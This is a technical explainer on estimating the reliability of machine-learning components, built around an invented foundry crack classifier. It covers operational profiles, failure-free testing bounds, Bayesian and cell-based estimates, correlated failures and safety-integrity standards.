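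The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Computers often store a parameter as a 32-bit number with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes a parameter of 0.05 by about four billionths. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁷, which can dominate everything the network calculates afterwards. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that most of the image networks it tested had at least one parameter in which a single flip reduced the network's accuracy by over 90%. It estimated that 40–50% of the parameters in larger networks had a bit whose flip would reduce accuracy by more than 10%. If each of those parameters has just one such bit out of 32, a random flip does that much damage about 1.4% of the time.

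Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compared random faults with chosen ones on ResNet-18, an image classifier stored with 8 bits per parameter. Flipping 100 random bits, which is the relevant test for ageing memory chips, lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand classes.

The foundry can check for permanent faults by sending a reference casting with a known crack past the camera every hour. This would also reveal a dirty lens or a broken cropping step, but not that the new metal cracks differently.

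### When the world changes

During COVID-19, many models kept running while their inputs changed within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, counted alerts from a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

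Those counts don't establish that the program had become less accurate. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But during the crisis, staff faced 2.2 times as many alerts per patient as before. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because so many seemed spurious, although the software had remained available until then.

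The grocery-delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a shop will have a product in stock, which depends on how much other customers buy. Fortune's *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports that panic buying cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 61%, which means the error rate rose more than fivefold, from 7% to 39%. Instacart could measure this quickly because its shoppers soon found out whether the product was on the shelf.

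### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots performance against time, from before a disruption until after the recovery. If Q(t) is the performance at time t and Q₀ the normal level, the share of normal performance kept over a period T is

R = (1/T) ∫ Q(t)/Q₀ dt.

Suppose the new metal cuts the foundry classifier's share of correct outputs from 95% to 60% for 10 days, and retraining then restores it at a steady rate over 20 days. The loss is 35 points for 10 days, plus an average of 17.5 points for 20 days, or 700 point-days. Normal performance over 100 days is 9,500 point-days, so the component keeps about 93% of it. A resilience score is meaningless without its period, because the same disruption gives a score of 75% over the 30 days it lasts and 98% over a year.

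The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Mishra and colleagues distinguish sudden failure, slow decline and graceful degradation. They also distinguish recoveries that end below, at or above the old level. A complete outage of a little over seven days would also produce a loss of 700 point-days. The foundry would much prefer the outage, because a stopped line releases no cracked castings. If the classifier keeps running and both its error rates rise to 40%, it misses 40 defects in every 10,000 castings instead of 5, and sends 3,960 sound castings to a bench that can take 600.

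Drawing the curve requires measuring performance throughout the disruption. If the foundry checks 100 random castings a day and finds 60 correct outputs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the foundry can't tell exactly which day recovery was complete. The start of the disruption is even harder to date. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual's draft and not a standard, proposes terms for incidents in which outputs go wrong without an error message. The intervals it defines begin when the information reaches someone responsible, so a company could report a recovery time of two hours for a model that had been wrong for two months.

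### Fallback, rollback and safe shutdown

A fallback, such as a simpler model or a person, takes over from the component. To test it, the foundry disconnects the classifier without warning and measures how long the switch takes, how many castings the fallback can handle and how many defects it misses. If the fallback is the inspector, the line can run at only 6% of its usual speed because that is all her bench can handle.

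Rollback means returning to an earlier version. To test it, a tester reinstalls the old model with its old pipeline and threshold, runs stored pictures through the restored system, and checks that the outputs match the recorded ones. Rollback works well after a bad update but does not help when the world has changed, because the older model learned from even older data.

Safe shutdown puts the system in a state where it can do no harm. The foundry can build its gate so that a spring pushes every casting towards the bench unless a fresh "release" signal arrives. Engineers test this by pulling out the cable, cutting the power, and freezing the program when its last output was "release". The sepsis program has no harmless state, because switching it off also removes its correct alerts.

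All three need a trigger. A watchdog timer detects within a second that the classifier has stopped responding, but it can't detect wrong outputs. The foundry also needs an alarm that goes off when a measured quantity, such as the share of castings held, passes a limit. Testers can replay pictures with a known change and time the alarm. Such an alarm would have worked in the sepsis case, because the alert rate more than doubled. It would miss a new type of crack if the classifier released castings with that crack as often as sound ones, because the share held wouldn't change.

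### What rehearsals can establish

Twenty successful drills in a row, which take five years at one per quarter, support a success rate of at least 86% at one-sided 95% confidence. That figure holds only if real disruptions resemble the drills. Google tested its London generators every quarter, but the controllers failed in a state those tests evidently had not covered, with one breaker open and the other feed dead. The testing had helped bring about that state by finding a fault that led to a repair.

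Recovery systems also add new ways to fail. Surfing Complexity reports that services at the disaster-recovery site of Workday, a maker of personnel software, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases in November 2026 and left their data inconsistent. In September, failed maintenance on a database at the code-hosting site GitHub triggered a failover, an automatic switch to a spare. Several other copies then stopped updating, and full recovery took 21 hours. Surfing Complexity conjectures that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either the repair of a minor problem or a subsystem meant to improve reliability. Nobody reports the many failovers that work, so these cases can't show that spare systems do more harm than good.

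Drills are still useful for the disasters they imitate. If pulling the cable leaves the foundry's gate open, engineers can fix the gate that afternoon. Drilling for a pandemic or an unfamiliar alloy is harder, because engineers would have to guess in advance how the foundry's inputs will change, and a successful drill for one guess is little evidence about the others.

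## How test results become an estimated probability of failure

A drill or a test set shows how a component performs on chosen inputs, but people who rely on the component want to know how likely it is to fail on the next input from ordinary use. Estimating this probability of failure on demand requires the failure rate on each kind of input and the share of ordinary use that each kind makes up.

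### One classifier, two plants

Suppose the foundry's camera photographs 70% of castings in normal light, 25% in dim light and 5% through a wet lens. The classifier is wrong on 2%, 8% and 32% of these castings, counting needless holds as well as missed defects. (All these numbers are invented.) Its overall error rate is

0.70 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.014 + 0.020 + 0.016 = 5%.

A second plant installs the same classifier next to a washing station, where the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The error rate there is 0.010 + 0.024 + 0.064, or 9.8%. The classifier has the same error rate as before in each condition, but the second plant gets nearly twice as many errors overall. The wet lens causes about two thirds of them, so a wiper that kept the lens dry would cut the rate to about 4%.

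A language model's reliability also depends on the mix of questions it receives. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 84% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 62%. Zhao concludes that a reliability claim has to specify which users it covers.

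The number of faults in a program isn't enough to estimate its probability of failure, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

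Testers who want to find faults choose hard inputs. Zhao contrasts this with acceptance testing, which needs inputs in the proportions of real use. If the foundry tests 1,000 castings in each of its three conditions, it will find about 420 errors in 3,000, or 14%, which is not the error rate at either plant. The foundry can still estimate each plant's error rate by weighting the rates for the three conditions by that plant's share of castings in each.

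### Estimating an operational profile

To estimate the shares, the foundry can log pictures from ordinary production and count how many belong to each condition. Nobody has to inspect the castings, so the log can be much larger than a labelled test set. It needs to be large because a small sample leaves the shares uncertain. If 5 of 100 logged pictures show a wet lens, the 95% interval for that share runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The overall error rate could then be between 4.2% and 6.8%, even if the error rates for the three conditions are exactly right.

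A log also says nothing definite about conditions that haven't occurred yet. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles this with an imprecise Dirichlet model, which in effect adds a few imaginary demands to the log and lets them belong to any condition. If m of M logged demands belong to a condition and there are s imaginary ones, the expected share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s).

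With s = 2, the wet lens gets an expected share of 4.9% to 6.9%. Smoke in front of the camera, which never appears in the log, gets 0% to 2%. If the classifier were wrong on every smoky picture, smoke could add almost two percentage points to the error rate. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior and don't include ordinary sampling error.

Profiles for language models are harder to estimate, because they have to cover languages, intentions, earlier conversation and attached documents. Zhao notes that important kinds of request may be rare, that privacy limits what providers can record, and that only some users give feedback. Requests with the same meaning can also have different failure rates. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats.

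The foundry's complaints agent, for example, might handle 99% of complaints correctly when the serial number comes first and 80% when it comes last. If 30% of customers put it last, the agent succeeds on 93.3% of complaints. A test with a single template would give either 99% or 80%. The profile must therefore include both what customers complain about and how they write. A log of real messages already contains both, however, and Zhao warns against counting the variation twice.

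### How many demands without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each demand. The chance that it gets through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below α, a tester who has seen n demands without a failure can reject p, and every larger failure probability, with confidence 1 − α. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and taking logarithms gives the number of demands the tester needs:

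n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p at 95% confidence. For equipment that runs continuously at a failure rate λ, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so the tester needs about 3/λ failure-free hours for the same confidence.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free exposure needed | In practice |
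|---|---|---|
| at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands | three shifts at the foundry |
| at most 1 in 100,000 demands | about 300,000 demands | three months at the foundry |
| at most 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours | one machine for 342,000 years |

A good component can easily fail such a test. The foundry's classifier releases a defective casting on 0.05% of demands, half the limit in the first row, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 castings without a dangerous failure. If the foundry instead tests about 19,400 castings and accepts up to 12 dangerous failures, the classifier passes 82% of the time and the confidence is still 95%. The foundry has to choose the number of castings and the number of failures it will accept before testing, because extending a failed test until it passes would invalidate the confidence level.

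The rule also rests on four assumptions, and ML components put all of them under strain.

The demands must be independent. If each melt produces ten castings, and the classifier gets all ten right or all ten wrong, then 2,995 castings amount to only about 300 independent trials, which support a bound of 1 in 100 on the probability of failure.

Test results can be counted together only while the component stays the same. A foundry that makes 100,000 castings a month and retrains its model monthly has to restart the count each time, so even a month without failures can't support an upper bound on the probability of failure below about 1 in 33,000. For a language model, Zhao counts the system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing as part of the tested configuration, and the provider may change some of these without telling anyone.

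Test inputs must follow the profile of use. Suppose the foundry tests at the first plant, finds no dangerous failures, and moves the classifier to the second, where wet-lens pictures are four times as common. In the worst case, all the remaining failures occur on those pictures, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 at the first plant becomes 4 in 1,000 at the second.

Finally, a test counts only the failures that somebody recognizes. If the inspector who checks the released castings overlooks a fifth of the defective ones, 2,995 castings without a recorded failure support an upper bound of only 1 in 800 on the probability of failure. The test is weaker still if the inspector tends to overlook the same hairline cracks as the classifier.

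### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They considered target failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. Testing to these targets would take impossibly long, and they rejected two apparent ways around the problem.

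Using a reliability growth model doesn't help establish very low failure rates. The Musa–Okumoto model forecast a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the foundry's gauge program after 76,000 castings, but it would need about 9.5 billion castings to forecast 1 in a billion.

The other approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If they shared 1% of their failures, this would happen a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. The team would have to test the versions together for billions of hours to see how often both fail, and the second version was supposed to make such long tests unnecessary.

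Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a broader starting point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and they argue that the obstacle is more often showing that a system meets the requirements than building it. A system may well be reliable enough without anybody being able to prove it. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour or per cycle prompted the 1993 paper.

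IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. But another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

More modest claims are still possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so he warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The foundry's bound of 1 in 1,000 takes three shifts of testing, and the test is worth running even though aircraft software needs a bound a million times tighter.

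### What prior evidence can add

The failure-free rule uses only the test results. Bayesian methods also use earlier evidence, such as the record of a similar product. The assessor begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior.

A prior that treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely barely changes the number of demands required. After n failure-free demands, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^(n+1), so reaching 95% for 1 in 1,000 takes 2,994 demands instead of 2,995. A more optimistic prior from the same mathematical family is equivalent to adding failure-free demands. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours after a year of testing, the prior would have to be equivalent to nearly 3 billion failure-free hours, which few assessors could defend.

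Other priors assign some probability to a program having no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the foundry's gauge program has none, and believes that if it does have faults, it fails once in 1,000 demands. After 2,995 failure-free demands, her confidence that it has no faults rises to 99.4%. If she instead believes that a faulty program would fail once in 100,000 demands, her confidence rises to only 90.3%. She can't determine from the test which belief is right. This approach doesn't work for a classifier, because everybody expects it to make some errors.

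Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the dependence on such details. The assessor states only what she can defend, and then looks for the prior that fits her statement and gives the claim the least support. Say she is 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. After n failure-free demands, the claim has a posterior probability of

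0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n),

which reaches 95% at n = 830. Her prior evidence has saved more than two thirds of the testing. If she had been only 50% sure beforehand, she would have needed 3,270 demands, more than under the plain rule.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies this method to a classifier with two kinds of failure, false positives with probability P and false negatives with probability Q. The assessor states beliefs about P and Q jointly. This suits the foundry because needless holds there are 99 times as common as missed defects, so a bound on P + Q would give very little information about missed defects, which are the dangerous failures.

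For ML components, someone still has to supply the prior evidence. An old version's record may not apply to a retrained network, and an assessor can't tell from a good development process how many errors the network learned. One group of researchers has tried to get the missing evidence from robustness tests.

### Adding up small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a model that estimates a classifier's probability of misclassification on a random input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it to larger inputs and to robots. The basic version works like this:

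1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, measure how far apart the closest examples with different labels are.
2. Give each cell a correct label. If it contains labelled examples, use theirs. If their labels conflict, count the classifier as always wrong in that cell. If the cell is empty, run the classifier on random inputs from it and take the majority answer as correct.
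3. Estimate each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill on every logged input and adds up the hills.
4. Estimate the local error rate by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell and counting wrong labels.
5. Multiply each cell's share of use by its local error rate and add up the products.

The result is

λ = Σ (share of cell i) × (error rate in cell i),

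the same sum that gave 5% and 9.8% for the two plants. The plants' three conditions are far too coarse to be cells, since each contains both sound and defective castings, but the arithmetic is identical.

The model also combines the uncertainties in the shares and the error rates into an upper bound on the probability of failure, assuming that they are all independent. If the foundry measured each of its three error rates on 400 castings and knew the shares exactly, the upper bound at the first plant would be about 6.2% at 97.5% confidence. That is well below the 9.8% at the second plant, so even a tight bound can be too low if it is calculated with the wrong profile.

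The method depends on different classes lying far enough apart that no cell contains examples of more than one. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that examples of different classes in real image collections are much further apart than the changes that robustness tests usually permit. This looks doubtful for the foundry, because its hairline crack changes no pixel value by more than 18/255, or about 0.07. A cell that extends 0.1 in every direction from a sound casting, the size used for one of the image collections, would also contain the same casting with the crack. The method would then count releasing the cracked casting as correct.

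### What the experiments found

Both teams tried the model on artificial datasets of two-dimensional points, including one from a Siemens challenge, and on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table compares the estimates with the ordinary error rate on test data.

| Data and network | Version of the model | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | both | 1.80% | 0.49% |
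| Artificial points, sparse | both | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | both | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits, ordinary training | Zhao and colleagues | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| Digits, ordinary training | Dong and colleagues | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| Digits, adversarial training | Dong and colleagues | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | Zhao and colleagues | 8.53% | 23.4% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | Dong and colleagues | 8.54% | 31.5% |
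| Photographs, adversarial training | Dong and colleagues | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues take the differences between the columns as a sign that their estimate contains more information than the test error. They point out, for instance, that the Siemens classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common, so weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raises the estimate above the plain average over cells.

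But the model assumes that the data represent actual use. If the test data do too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and the two columns should agree apart from sampling error. The most likely explanation for the tenfold gap on the sparse points is the rule for empty cells. The Siemens square and the sparse dataset each have 62,500 cells. Wherever the classifier is consistently wrong in an empty cell, its own majority vote is taken as the correct answer, so the estimate omits those errors.

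The published upper bounds are also doubtful. For the Siemens points, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That fits the formula only if the column labelled as variances lists standard deviations. If the label is correct, the bound should be about 0.88%, which is still less than half the test error.

For the digits, the estimates from the two versions of the model differ by a factor of 77. Both versions apparently assessed the same network, since its training and test errors are identical in both papers. The later version seems to count the profile twice. It picks pictures at random from the collection, tests the surroundings of each, and weights each result by how common such pictures are. If the collection already reflects use, common pictures also appear more often in the sample, so the weighting counts their frequency again. With 1,000 logged pictures from the first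 plant, a plain average of the error rates gives the correct 5%, but weighting every picture again by the share of its condition gives 2.8%. The calculation also used 70,000 digits, the size of the whole collection. Of these, 60,000 were training pictures, on which a network usually makes fewer errors.

The high estimates for photographs probably have a different cause. The local error rate for photographs is an average over random noise of up to 0.1 in every pixel value, and PRBench found that an ordinary network kept only about 62% of its correct answers under such noise. So 31.5% is a plausible error rate for a camera with that much noise, but 8.5% is closer to the true rate for a clean camera. Adversarial training cut the 31.5% estimate to 9.7% but nearly doubled the test error.

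### From pictures to robots

In two dimensions, checking all 62,500 Siemens cells at 0.04 seconds each takes about 42 minutes. A third coordinate would increase the number of cells to 15.6 million. Each of the foundry's pictures has 40,000 pixel values, so dividing each value's range in half would produce 2^40,000 cells. Nearly all of these would be empty, and most would represent images that look like static.

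Zhao and colleagues first tried testing only the most heavily used cells. Testers can then assume that the classifier is always wrong in the untested cells. This keeps the estimate cautious, but if the tested cells cover 99% of use, the estimate can never fall below 1%. Testers can instead assume an average error rate for the untested cells, but then the estimate is no longer a safe upper limit. Dong and colleagues replaced this method with the random sample of pictures described above.

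Both versions also compress the pictures with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reduce a picture to a few numbers and restore it from them. Each digit becomes 8 numbers and each photograph 16, so kernel density estimation has to work in only 8 or 16 dimensions. The profile lacks any detail lost in compression, so an autoencoder that blurred away hairline cracks would be useless to the foundry. In one of the robot studies, the autoencoder blurred the background.

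Local errors can be too rare to find by plain sampling. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, a chance of one in a million becomes six successive chances of one in ten, which takes 6,000 runs at 1,000 per stage instead of several million. For one digit, the method gave a local error rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹. This rate applies only to uniform random noise around that one image. Even with splitting, each photograph took 6.74 seconds, or about 47 hours for the 25,000 in the final estimate. Dong and colleagues designed the model so that testers can swap in a better local estimator, and the exact binomial test of Mu and Lim is an obvious candidate.

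The case studies applied the model to two robots and a medical tool. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognize six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, in a virtual wave tank. Adversarial training lowered its estimated failure probability, although its mean average precision (a standard score for object detection) fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On a real ground vehicle that recognized five traffic signs, the same training reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

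The medical tool CORONET uses 11 inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Its estimated failure probability agreed with the result of 100,000 plain random samples. This agreement is a useful check on the sampling, but only the outcomes of new patients could confirm that the estimate is right.

### Successors for language models and agents

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces cells with domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, and the operational profile supplies the weights. The method, HIP-LLM, uses a set of priors instead of a single one and reports the range of resulting posteriors.

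HIP-LLM also predicts the chance that the next n tasks will all succeed. To do this, it calculates that chance for each possible failure probability and averages the results, weighted by how likely each probability is. Using the average failure probability instead would give the wrong answer. Suppose the foundry thinks a new classifier's probability of releasing a defective casting is equally likely to be 0 or 0.001 per casting. The average is 0.0005, which would give a 61% chance of completing a shift of 1,000 castings without releasing a defective one. The correct figure is 68%, the average of the 100% chance if the probability is 0 and the 37% chance if it is 0.001. HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a session without memory, so it doesn't cover agents that carry information from one task to the next.

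*More Agents, More Reliable?* covers workflows in which several agents share a task. It estimates each agent's probability of failure on demand in each subdomain, combines these estimates according to the workflow's logic (for example, the result is wrong only if both the agent and its checker fail), and then averages over the operational profile. Averaging first can underestimate how often agents fail together. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both and independent failures within each kind. Each agent fails on 20.5% of tasks overall, and squaring that gives a joint failure rate of 4.2%. Working by subdomain gives 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.40², or 8.0%, which is higher because both agents fail mostly on the hard tasks.

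Zhao, who also co-wrote HIP-LLM and both versions of the cell model, has since set out a research plan for whole language-model services. His example is a customer-support system that passes only if, at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. Under the failure-free rule, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. Running them would take less work than the preparation, because the team must first decide what counts as serious, learn how its customers write, and find out how often its judges are wrong. Zhao proposes methods for each step but says that nobody has yet validated them together.

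## Why good metrics fall short of an engineering guarantee

To sell to the brake maker, the foundry must put its classifier's reliability into a contract. It can offer an accuracy of 95%, a recall of 95% (both numbers are still invented), and perhaps a calibration error and a robust accuracy. The brake maker's engineers need a promise about how the component will perform on a particular production line, but these figures describe how the model performed on a set of pictures, so the engineers still won't know how many defective castings to plan for.

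### What a guarantee contains

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. An engineer who builds a system around a machine-learning component also needs an upper bound on its failure rate, with a confidence level, and a rule for deciding when the evidence no longer applies.

| Element | A claim the foundry could sign | "95% accurate on our test set" |
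|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | release of a casting with a crack over 2 mm | any wrong output, so a needless hold counts as much as a missed crack |
| Operating envelope | current alloy, moulds 1 to 5, lamps at 60% power or more | whatever the test pictures happened to show |
| Bound | at most 1 failure in 1,000 castings | none, since 95% is an observed average |
| Confidence level | 95% | none, unless the supplier gives the number of castings |
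| Expiry | any change to the model, pipeline, threshold, camera or alloy, and one year at the latest | none |

The classifier's actual rate of dangerous failures is 5 in 10,000. The bound is twice that because it must allow for chance in the test. Some gaps in the right-hand column are easy to fill afterwards. If the foundry kept its test results, it can count the missed cracks separately and compute a confidence interval. The envelope is harder to reconstruct. If nobody recorded the lamp power for the test pictures, the foundry can't tell whether the result covers dim light.

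### Five metrics, over 500 models

A supplier might hope that several good scores make up for a missing guarantee. Corso and four colleagues at Stanford examined how much one good score implies about the others. They tested 521 image classifiers (234 ready-made, 287 newly trained) on three tasks: recognizing animal species, classifying land use from satellite images, and finding cancer in tissue samples. For each model, they measured ordinary accuracy, the fractions of that accuracy kept on changed data and under attack, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs unlike its training data.

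The study subtracted the average effect of each training method before comparing the metrics, so that a method that raised two metrics at once would not by itself create a correlation. Most pairs of metrics then had an R² below 0.2, meaning that one metric accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other. At an R² of 0.2, knowing a model's score on one metric narrows the typical spread of its score on the other by only about 11% (1 − √0.8).

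CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, reports in its summary for policymakers that almost every change to the training improved only one metric. The main exception was starting from a pre-trained model, one that had already learned a loosely related task. This improved all the reliability metrics but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

The paper's own results are more mixed. Combining several models improved every metric except the detection of foreign inputs. It raised the average of the five scores by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for pre-training. Ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, also raised the average by about 0.08. Its largest gains were in calibration, where CSET reports no clear improvement. Only adversarial training consistently helped against attacks. All these gains compare the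 best model in each group with the best baseline, so a group with more models had more chances to get a high score by luck.

The weak correlations also depend partly on how Corso and his colleagues defined robustness. They divided accuracy on changed data by ordinary accuracy, which removes any tendency for the two to rise together. On the animal and satellite tasks, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more accurate on changed data. The relationship was much weaker on the cancer task, where the changed data came from other hospitals. An engineer can't tell beforehand which of these cases a new task will resemble.

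CSET concludes that properties nobody measured, including real-world performance, may not improve when the measured ones do. That goes beyond the five properties in the study, but it is the safer assumption. The foundry can't infer from good recall and a small calibration error that its classifier will work with a second camera, so it has to test with that camera. The weak correlations also have an advantage, because fixing one property, such as using temperature scaling to improve calibration, seldom makes another worse.

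### From the component to the system

Even a complete claim about a component may not determine the system's failure rate. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no single part seems to have failed.

Engineers often add a part whose job is to catch another part's errors. The foundry's classifier releases 5 defective castings in 10,000, or 500 per million. Suppose the foundry adds a second check further down the line that misses 1% of defects. If the two fail independently, only 5 defective castings per million get past both. If the second check is blind to a tenth of the classifier's misses, and misses 1% of the rest, the number is

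500 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 54.5 per million,

about eleven times as many. A better second check would hardly help. Even if it missed only 0.1% of the rest, about 50 per million would still get out.

Testing the second check by itself would probably not reveal the problem, because it would miss about 15 of 1,000 ordinary defective castings instead of 10. The foundry has to test it on defective castings that the classifier has already released. If the check catches all 299 in a sample of 299, the foundry can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of them. But the classifier releases only one defective casting for every 2,000 castings produced, so collecting 299 takes about 598,000 castings, or six months of production, and someone has to find all 299 among the castings it released.

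Two checks often miss the same defects because they learned from the same data. A second camera classifier trained on the same photographs, for example, also learns from the inspectors who labeled castings with hairline cracks near the rim as sound. A pressure test uses neither photographs nor labels, but a crack too fine for the camera to detect may also be too fine to leak.

Knight and Leveson showed in the 1980s that, in ordinary software, separately written versions of one program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents write 48 programs from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. They also found substantial overlap in the programs' failures. The same paper cites evidence that the errors of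 different models become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge is biased towards models that resemble it. A second language model that reviews the complaints agent's decisions is therefore weaker protection than its error rate suggests. Pan and colleagues propose measuring directly how often components fail together.

### What standards and laws require

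Industrial safety engineers work with numerical limits on dangerous failures. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For a safety function that is needed at most once a year, Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the SIL 4 range as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per demand. For functions needed more often, the limit is an hourly rate, which Microchip's *Rationale* gives as 1 to 10 dangerous failures per billion hours for SIL 4.

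A demand on a safety function is an occasion on which it has to act, which for the foundry means the arrival of a defective casting. The classifier misses 5 of every 100 defective castings, or 5 × 10⁻², which would only be SIL 1 under these ranges. It would be a mistake to divide the 5 misses by all 10,000 castings, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ and falls in the range for SIL 3, because most of those castings are not demands. Because about 1,000 defective castings arrive every month, the hourly limits apply to the classifier instead of these ranges. If a shift of 1,000 castings lasts eight hours, the classifier has a dangerous failure about every 16 hours, while the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, is one in 100,000 hours.

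Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reproduces text from the IEC, explains that a SIL applies to a safety function, not to a system or any part of one. A supplier therefore can't correctly describe a neural network as "SIL 4". At the foundry, the camera, classifier and gate perform the safety function together.

According to itemis, a software company, the numerical limits apply to random hardware failures. It considers the probability of software faults impossible to assess meaningfully, which is why the standard demands stricter development methods at higher levels. Those methods include careful specification, so they suit the foundry's gauge program better than its classifier, which is a learned function and has no specification. The argument against probabilities is also too strong. The classifier's faults are systematic, because it always gives the same output for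 the same picture, but the castings that trigger them arrive unpredictably, and the foundry can estimate how often that happens.

The second edition of IEC 61508 is in force, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The 2025 draft of the third edition's first part, previewed in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, adds a clarification on artificial intelligence to the scope. For the newly clarified topics, the draft sets requirements only for hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to external guidance. The draft second part adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

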